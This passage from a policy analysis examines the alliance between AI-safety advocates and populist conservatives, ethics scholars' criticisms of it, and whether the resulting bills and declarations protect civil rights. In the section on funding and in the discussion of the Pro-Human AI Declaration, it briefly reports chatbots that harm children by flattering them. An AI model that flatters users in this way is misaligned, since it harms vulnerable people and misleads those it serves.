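| AI LEAD Act | Mainly injured people, who could sue, and the courts |
| Defeat of the state-law moratorium | The states, which kept the power they already had |

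The objection is strongest for the first three measures. It is much weaker against the AI LEAD Act, because a family can sue a company without trusting the administration. However, courts can only identify harm after the fact, as three policy researchers argued in an article that Hendrix summarises. The objection hardly applies to the moratorium. Populists helped to defeat it, which preserved Democratic states' power to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination. An ethics scholar who refused to work with conservatives on that vote would have put those laws at risk.

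Defenders of new federal laws can also point out that the administration already has power over AI companies without them. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model by using export controls that Congress had not designed for that purpose. A law with clear procedures might limit such improvisation, although officials may well stretch the new law too.

### Do money and attention leave present harms behind?

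In *Stanford, are you awake?*, a 2026 manifesto in Critical AI, a group of Stanford students and academics argue that funding from AI labs, large technology companies and effective altruist groups steers public debate towards speculative risks such as superintelligence. They say this leaves other harms "strategically buried": mass surveillance, military uses of AI, environmental damage from data centres, chatbots that harm children by flattering them, and the exploitation of hidden workers. They do not mention AI safety advocates' alliance with populist conservatives.

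In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jacob Metcalf, a programme director at the research institute Data & Society, said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. These fellowships place advisers in lawmakers' offices. He asked how many other worldviews could have been heard if the money had not all gone to one ideology. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in the same interview that computer science professors had taken money from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation to buy time away from teaching without asking what the money was meant to promote. She added that she kept meeting people who said they did not agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community.

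Metcalf's example is more persuasive than the general claim about funding. A donor who gives money to prevent extinction would probably not otherwise have spent it on fighting hiring discrimination, so civil-rights groups may lose nothing. But a congressional office has only a few people who handle technology, so a safety fellow there fills a job that could have gone to someone from a civil-rights organisation.

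Evidence on lawmakers' attention supports the critics less well. When Sanders said that the Senate had held no serious discussion of existential risk, Bender and Hanna objected and cited Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums. By Bender's own count, only one of the nine forums was entirely about existential risk. Safety advocates could take this as proof that the subject did not displace others.

The outreach to populists has probably shifted the safety groups' public message towards present harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, and that some videos it backs never mention the direst forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements are about jobs and children, and Humans First campaigns about data centres. Two of the five harms on the Stanford group's list, data centres and chatbots that hurt children, are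 now among the alliance's main themes.

The other three get less attention. Humans First opposes unconstitutional surveillance, but an audience that wants visa restrictions is hard to rally behind the hidden workers, many of them abroad, who label data for AI companies. The risk for ethics scholars is therefore more specific than the Stanford group suggests. Campaigns against harms that conservative voters recognise in their own lives may get money and advertising, while those against harms that fall mainly on minorities, immigrants and foreign workers do not.

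Better advertising would probably not reassure Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton sociologist who gave the keynote at the Leadership Conference's meeting. She argued that frightening and utopian stories about technology both rest on the assumption that technology determines what happens to people. She wanted her audience to reject the idea that any of it is inevitable and to imagine alternatives. Safety advocates who campaign for a ban on superintelligence also deny that it is inevitable, so they agree with her on this point more than her criticism of dystopian stories implies.

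### Are the ideas behind AI safety suspect?

TESCREAL, the acronym that Gebru and Torres coined, covers seven ideologies. Three of them are transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and the other four are less familiar:

- **Extropianism** looks forward to settling space and creating minds very different from ours.
- **Singularitarianism** holds that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence.
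- **Cosmism** is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that studies how to reason and decide better.

Gebru and Torres treat all seven as an overlapping bundle with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

In the 2024 interview, Torres said the concept helps explain why people founded the AI company DeepMind, since the desire for profit explains only why Google bought it. Torres says that two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already belonged to circles that regarded superintelligence as the most important event in human history. They believed that if it went well, people would live forever and spread to the stars, and if it went badly, the machine would destroy everyone by accident. Torres believes that the same ideas produced OpenAI, Anthropic and the field of AI safety. Torres spent much of a decade in the movement working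 on AI safety before turning against it.

Populist conservatives want to stop machines from replacing humanity. If the safety movement's founders wanted to delay superintelligence only until they could safely build a posthuman future, they would be recruiting pastors and *War Room* listeners for a purpose those people would abhor. Hanna and Maréchal hinted at this accusation on the podcast when Hanna sarcastically called effective altruists "pro-human" and Maréchal corrected her, "Pro post-human."

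The most detailed reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the concept reveals shared assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligence from Earth should spread through space. Brennan compares these assumptions to the belief in elections that Republicans and Democrats share, which would strike a medieval peasant more than anything they argue about.

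According to Brennan, Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held all of them. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Torres also relies on thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify killing people, and Brennan finds little evidence that anyone has acted on them. The safety advocates' concern does not depend on unusual ethics, because someone who believes that AI may kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry for the sake of people alive today. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about the facts, and notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

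Brennan's distinction matters for the alliance because most of its members hold none of the seven beliefs. Bannon, Hawley and Allen attack transhumanism at least as fiercely as Gebru does, and Metcalf's description of the TESCREAL vision as "in some ways a very anti-human idea" resembles what speakers say at the National Conservatism Conference. The accusation can therefore apply only to the safety organisations and their donors, and if they are hiding a posthuman agenda, these conservatives are the allies most likely to turn on them for it.

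The TESCREAL concept is least useful for deciding whom to support. Maréchal calls the spending in the 2026 primaries a proxy war between "two rival TESCREAL camps", the accelerationists aligned with Trump and the effective altruists. The label may describe the donors' intellectual history correctly, but the accelerationists were spending to prevent AI regulation and the effective altruists to promote it. A civil-rights advocate who treated them as equivalent would ignore a difference that affects which laws get passed.

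### Progressives who blame their own side

Some progressives think that ethics scholars and their allies should spend less effort criticising the populists' campaign and more building a better one. In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer that the left was leaving the politics of AI to the populist right by dismissing the technology as "fancy autocomplete". The journalist Brian Merchant replied that the left already led the opposition to AI. Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, despite leading the California coalition.

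She thinks the left has policies but has failed to turn them into a public campaign, partly because it has less money than the right or the safety groups. She says the safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". Olle Häggström had the opposite impression, that most of the hostility came from the ethics side.

Bracy's main complaint is that "our work lacks soul". She argues that progressives talk about algorithmic bias, surveillance capitalism and corporate power, terms that mean little to most people, while conservatives talk about children, marriage and the dignity of work, which is where people encounter AI. She says the most compelling case for regulating AI she has heard came from Bannon, in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. She wants progressives to keep their analysis of corporate power and connect it to a story about what it means to be human, which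 she thinks the Pro-Human AI Declaration begins to do.

Her advice would be difficult to follow, because progressives disagree about whether to use AI and so will struggle to agree on a story about it. At Netroots Nation, a large progressive conference, in June 2026, about half the people in one workshop said they used AI regularly, and roughly as many said it caused more problems than it solved. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) also describes protesters who interrupted a display of AI campaign tools with signs such as "AI don't vote". At another conference that April, some organisers wanted a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control, while others thought the technology was beyond saving.

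Bracy replies to the sceptics that whether human-level AI is near "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because the technology is already changing people's lives. Maréchal thinks it matters a great deal, because policies based on a false belief will be bad. Bracy's view is reasonable for rules about chatbots, layoffs or data centres, which have the same justification whether or not superintelligence arrives. It works less well for the declaration she praises, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. Voters and lawmakers cannot judge how much to give up for that prohibition without deciding whether the danger is real.

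## Do the texts the allies backed protect civil rights?

Critics who say that safety advocates abandoned civil rights could mean any of three things, and each needs different proof. The texts the allies backed may not address discrimination, which anyone can check by reading them. Their backers may have given up a protection to win a vote or a signature. Proving this takes an earlier draft that contained the protection, or a negotiator who remembers dropping it. Or the texts may weaken protections people already have, for example by cancelling a state law against algorithmic discrimination.

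### Did the safety groups have a commitment to abandon?

The two best-known texts that safety groups published before 2025 contain no commitment on discrimination. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 dealt with propaganda, lost jobs and machines that people cannot control. The Center for AI Safety's statement from the same year was one sentence about extinction. Either group may have taken a position on discrimination elsewhere, such as in a policy paper or a reply to a regulator.

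The ethics scholars' own criticism also counts against the charge of abandonment. In 2022 and 2023 they complained that safety groups ignored the harms AI was already doing. If that was true, the groups had little to give up when they began courting Steve Bannon. "Neglect" describes their record better, and the neglect began well before the alliance.

Some of the left-wing organisations that joined in had already committed to protecting civil rights. In July 2025 more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan as a rival to the plan Donald Trump was about to publish. The AI Now Institute's list of those groups includes the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration eight months later, and Ekō, which collected 5,000 signatures for the ban on superintelligence. The charge of abandonment would be more serious against these three. But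 signing a text that omits civil rights does not withdraw support from one that includes them, and none of the three is known to have left the earlier coalition.

The table compares the texts that conservative allies signed or sponsored with the People's AI Action Plan.

| Text | Discrimination | Whom it protects | Who could enforce it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Absent; lists civil liberties | Everyone | Nobody | None |
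| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Absent; lists civil liberties and religious practice | Everyone, especially children | Nobody | None |
| Hawley's evaluation bill | Absent; testers look for an "erosion of civil liberties" | The public | Department of Energy | No preemption clause |
| GUARD Act | Absent | Minors who use chatbots | Justice Department | Unclear |
| AI LEAD Act | Not a named harm | People whom a defective AI system injures | Injured people, state attorneys general, US Attorney General | Unclear |
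| Blackburn's draft, December 2025 | Audits for bias on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation" | Those groups, plus minors, artists and electricity customers | Varies by section | Displaces state rules on catastrophic risk; spares general laws |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Audits for bias against viewpoints and political affiliations | People with political views, plus minors, artists and electricity customers | Varies by title | Spares general laws; some titles displace conflicting state laws |
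| People's AI Action Plan (launch text) | No use of the word; condemns rights violations in policing and immigration | Workers, patients and the communities AI affects most | Nobody | None |

### What the statement and the declaration leave out

Several of these texts refer to civil liberties, which differ from civil rights. Civil liberties are freedoms, such as speech and privacy, that a government or another powerful body must not take away, whereas civil-rights law guarantees equal treatment. A country could leave everyone free to speak and worship while a bank's software rejected black loan applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances.

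The omission of discrimination from the *Statement on Superintelligence* is easy to defend. Its one demand concerns a kind of AI that nobody had built, so a clause on discrimination would not have affected any lender or employer. One signatory, Mary Robinson, came closest to the subject at the launch. Hardin quotes her as hoping that AI could "advance human rights, tackle inequality, and protect our planet".

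None of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's declaration protects people from unequal treatment because of race, sex or disability. The declaration does protect "individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association", which includes the religious practice that matters to the pastors in the coalition. Lack of space can't excuse the omission, because other principles cover chatbots that flatter their users, legal personhood for AI, and the professional duties of AI systems that give financial advice.

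Several principles would still help a victim of discrimination. If an AI system rejected her application for a flat, the principle on transparency after failures would entitle her to find out why and who was responsible. She could correct her personal data, and the developer would be liable for defects. But these principles apply once somebody has established that a harm or a defect exists. Nothing in the declaration establishes that rejecting black applicants more often is a harm, and landlords and developers would dispute that it is.

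The declaration also relies heavily on majorities. It would require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, and for lifting the prohibition on superintelligence. Majority support is a good safeguard against a company that imposes its technology on everyone, but it protects immigrants and religious minorities poorly because the majority may be content with a system that treats them badly.

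There is no good evidence that the declaration's drafters traded a discrimination clause for conservative signatures. Even the least popular position won 94 per cent approval in New Orleans. Someone may have proposed a clause that fell far short of that, or nobody may have proposed one because it was predictably going to fail. A workshop draft or the recollections of the civil-liberties staff whom the institute listed as participants would settle the question.

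The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplementary statement, which does mention discrimination and civil rights, is the best clue to whether conservatives would have accepted a principle on discrimination. The Future of Life Institute published it on the same page as the declaration, and Bannon and Glenn Beck remained among the declaration's signatories. Conservatives might have accepted such a principle if someone had insisted, or they may have tolerated the statement's wording only because they were not signing it.

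### Civil liberties in Josh Hawley's bills

The evaluation bill that Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal comes closest to civil rights in its list of "adverse AI incidents". One item in the U.S. Congress text is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read strictly, the "and" could mean that an incident must damage all three at once. The senators probably did not intend this, because a later passage on the plan for permanent oversight treats threats to competition and to civil liberties separately.

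Testers could use their access to a company's training data to look for discrimination, but the programme is badly suited to it. The bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Software that ranks job applicants or scores tenants usually takes far fewer to train, unless its maker built it on top of one of the largest models. The testing would also be classified, so a civil-rights lawyer probably could not use the results in court.

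The bill's stated purpose is to help Congress "safeguard American citizens". That phrase leaves out the immigrants whom DAIR listed first among the people who deserve a say, although the testing programme does not depend on anyone's citizenship. The bill gives individuals no right to sue, but it also leaves state laws alone, so nobody loses a protection they already have.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley sponsored with Dick Durbin, might be more useful. Blackburn copied it into her draft, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), lists the harms covered by her version, including financial injury and psychological anguish. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could argue that it cost her a salary. She would have to show that the developer was careless, broke a promise about the product or sold a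 defective one, and a court would have to agree that bias is a defect. Civil-rights law mostly binds the employer who uses the tool, so the act could give her an extra claim against the company that built it.

### Whom would Marsha Blackburn's audits protect?

Blackburn's draft is the only one of these bills with a clause on discrimination, and its scope seems to have shrunk between versions.

The December 2025 version, summarized in the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, would have required regular audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". These included systems used in education, employment and law enforcement. Protected characteristics is the usual legal term for race, sex, religion, disability and similar grounds, so an auditor would have had to check whether a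 hiring tool rejected black applicants. Many AI ethics scholars have asked for such audits, but the summary justifies them by citing a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" and mentions no other victims.

The 291-page draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released on 18 March 2026 is narrower. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the audits under "Protecting Conservatives" and describes them as preventing "discrimination based on political affiliation". The law firms Latham & Watkins and Fox Rothschild, in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), both describe annual outside audits for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, and neither mentions race or sex.

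One article from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, is evidence against the law firms' reading because it still uses the wider phrase about protected characteristics. But it also repeats the December summary's description of the data centre rule almost word for word, so the phrase may be left over from that version. If the law firms are right, bias against people's politics is the only bias the bill would require anyone to audit.

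Blackburn's side can reasonably argue that an audit for political bias could cover a real gap, because federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex or religion but generally does not protect private-sector workers from discrimination over their politics. The audit would also protect a socialist as much as a Trump supporter. An auditor who sends a hiring tool two applications, identical except that one mentions a Republican club and the other a Democratic one, could run the same test with names that suggest different races. However, the March draft contains no instruction to do so, and a company paying for the audit has little reason to add that test voluntarily.

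The December audits were only a proposal, and existing civil-rights law would still apply, so this narrowing is not a reversal. It is not known whether the change was a trade, because Blackburn's office has not explained it or named anyone whose support it was meant to win.

The draft could also weaken protection in practice by writing into law Trump's executive order on "woke AI", which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. According to Latham & Watkins, vendors would have to meet standards that include historical accuracy and "ideological neutrality", and a vendor that failed would pay the cost of removing its system. Suppose a company wants to correct a model that gives worse advice to benefit claimants with foreign names. An official hostile to such corrections could call this one ideological, and the company might leave the model as it is rather than risk paying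 for its removal. That would be a misuse of the clause, which is the kind of risk Nathalie Maréchal's warning about who enforces laws concerned. A statute would also be harder for the next president to cancel than an executive order.

### Which safety groups supported Blackburn's draft?

Five weeks after the March release, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced her supporters in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), which lists the advocacy groups AI Policy Network, Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode AI. This is the clearest public link between safety groups and her office, and the best evidence for the critics. Endorsing a bill is a bigger commitment than signing a statement of principles, because the bill's clauses pass together, including those that a supporter would not have chosen.

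In these comments, the four groups praised other parts of the draft and did not mention the audits. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Network's executive director, welcomed federal testing for loss of control and for weaponisation by adversaries. Brad Carson of ARI talked about families, workers and public trust, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI about national security. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance called the draft "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation" and hoped to strengthen it, which could include changing the audits.

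In the same announcement, Mike Davis, who runs the conservative legal group Article III Project, praised Blackburn's draft bill for pushing back on "bias mandates" from Democratic states. He said Trump's executive order was meant to stop "coercive 'algorithmic discrimination' mandates" and that the bill put the president's vision into action. The safety groups may not share his reading, but they publicly backed a bill that another prominent supporter valued partly as a way to stop rules against algorithmic discrimination.

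Davis's reading goes further than the published descriptions of the bill. The December version would have displaced state rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI, which safety advocates had been winning in Democratic states, but it had no equivalent clause on discrimination. Fox Rothschild and Latham & Watkins agree that the March draft leaves alone "generally applicable" laws, those not specifically about AI, such as a ban on housing discrimination.

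It is unclear whether the exemption covers laws written specifically about AI, such as Colorado's. Fox Rothschild thinks it does, but the December wording was narrower, covering common law and sector-by-sector regulation that may address AI. Biometric Update, in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, expected the draft to override at least some state AI laws at a time when states were writing rules on algorithmic discrimination. Companies would surely test the question in court. The draft has not been shown to reverse civil rights protections, but it also doesn't clearly promise that state laws on algorithmic discrimination would survive.

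### What does a civil-rights agenda contain?

Much of the People's AI Action Plan would suit a populist. Its mission statement says lobbyists for "Big Tech and Big Oil" write the rules, and calls for good jobs, safe online spaces for children and affordable energy. Bannon could make most of these points on *War Room*, except the one about oil companies.

The plan differs from the declaration mainly in naming the government as a source of harm. It says that AI is mostly used in coercive settings such as immigration and policing, "where people's rights are routinely violated". It calls for teachers, workers, patients' carers and the communities most affected to decide how AI is used, including whether some technologies should never be used. The declaration directs most of its principles at companies, and although it calls for AI to be free from "authoritarian interests", it does not mention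 the police or immigration officers. A supporter of mass deportation could easily sign the declaration but would have to object to the plan.

The plan also has different members, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Color Of Change, the National Organization for Women, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR. Some of these groups have worked on discrimination for decades, and none depends on conservative signatures.

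The launch text is still a weak standard for judging the allies' bills. It does not contain the word "discrimination", it leaves the "concrete pathways" to its member organisations, and it contains no more enforceable protections than the declaration. The audits in Blackburn's December version would help a civil-rights lawyer more than either text, provided they covered race and sex.

### Did defeating the moratorium protect civil rights?

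The strongest evidence against the charge of abandonment is the July 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, which Hawley and Bannon helped to defeat. The moratorium would have blocked laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. Because it failed, states kept their power to pass and enforce such laws.

The compromise that Blackburn briefly accepted from Ted Cruz is a better test of what the populists contributed. Her list of those who needed protection, "kids, creators, and conservatives," did not include people who face discrimination from a hiring tool or a lender. If the deal had held, she might have won something for children while states lost the power to enforce discrimination laws for five years, which would have been close to the trade that critics fear. Bannon and others attacked the deal, and it collapsed.

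Conservatives defended the power of states to govern themselves, which a Democratic state can use for purposes they dislike. The benefit to Colorado's law counts as something the alliance did for civil rights even if Bannon didn't have that law in mind, but an accidental benefit is poor evidence that the allies would defend the same laws again. Members of the People's AI Action Plan also treated the vote as a victory. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen credited "massive public pressure", and neither he nor the coalition mentioned the Republicans who had broken with their party.

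The benefit has since shrunk, because Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its law dropped protections that EPIC considered important. Colorado was facing lawsuits at the time. Populist conservatives did not bring them, but one came from the Justice Department of the president most populist conservatives had supported. This reversal came from the administration rather than from anything the allies signed.

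The vote has had more practical effect than any clause in the table. *AI Legislative Status*, a summary published in the summer of 2026 by the lobbying firm Buchanan, reports that the only AI measure Congress had passed by then was a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes, so Blackburn's audits and Hawley's tests for eroded civil liberties have not yet protected or harmed anyone.

Negotiators could trade away civil rights protections in the next round of bargaining over preemption, because they already protect children more explicitly than people who face discrimination. The White House's framework of March 2026 asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Latham & Watkins report that it would let states still enforce general laws, and that its examples include child protection, fraud and consumer protection, but not civil rights. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. According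 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it spares state rules for minors but not state audit requirements. States might therefore be unable to require the largest developers to audit their models for racial bias, unless Lori Trahan's November revision, which lets states keep stricter laws, survives the negotiations.
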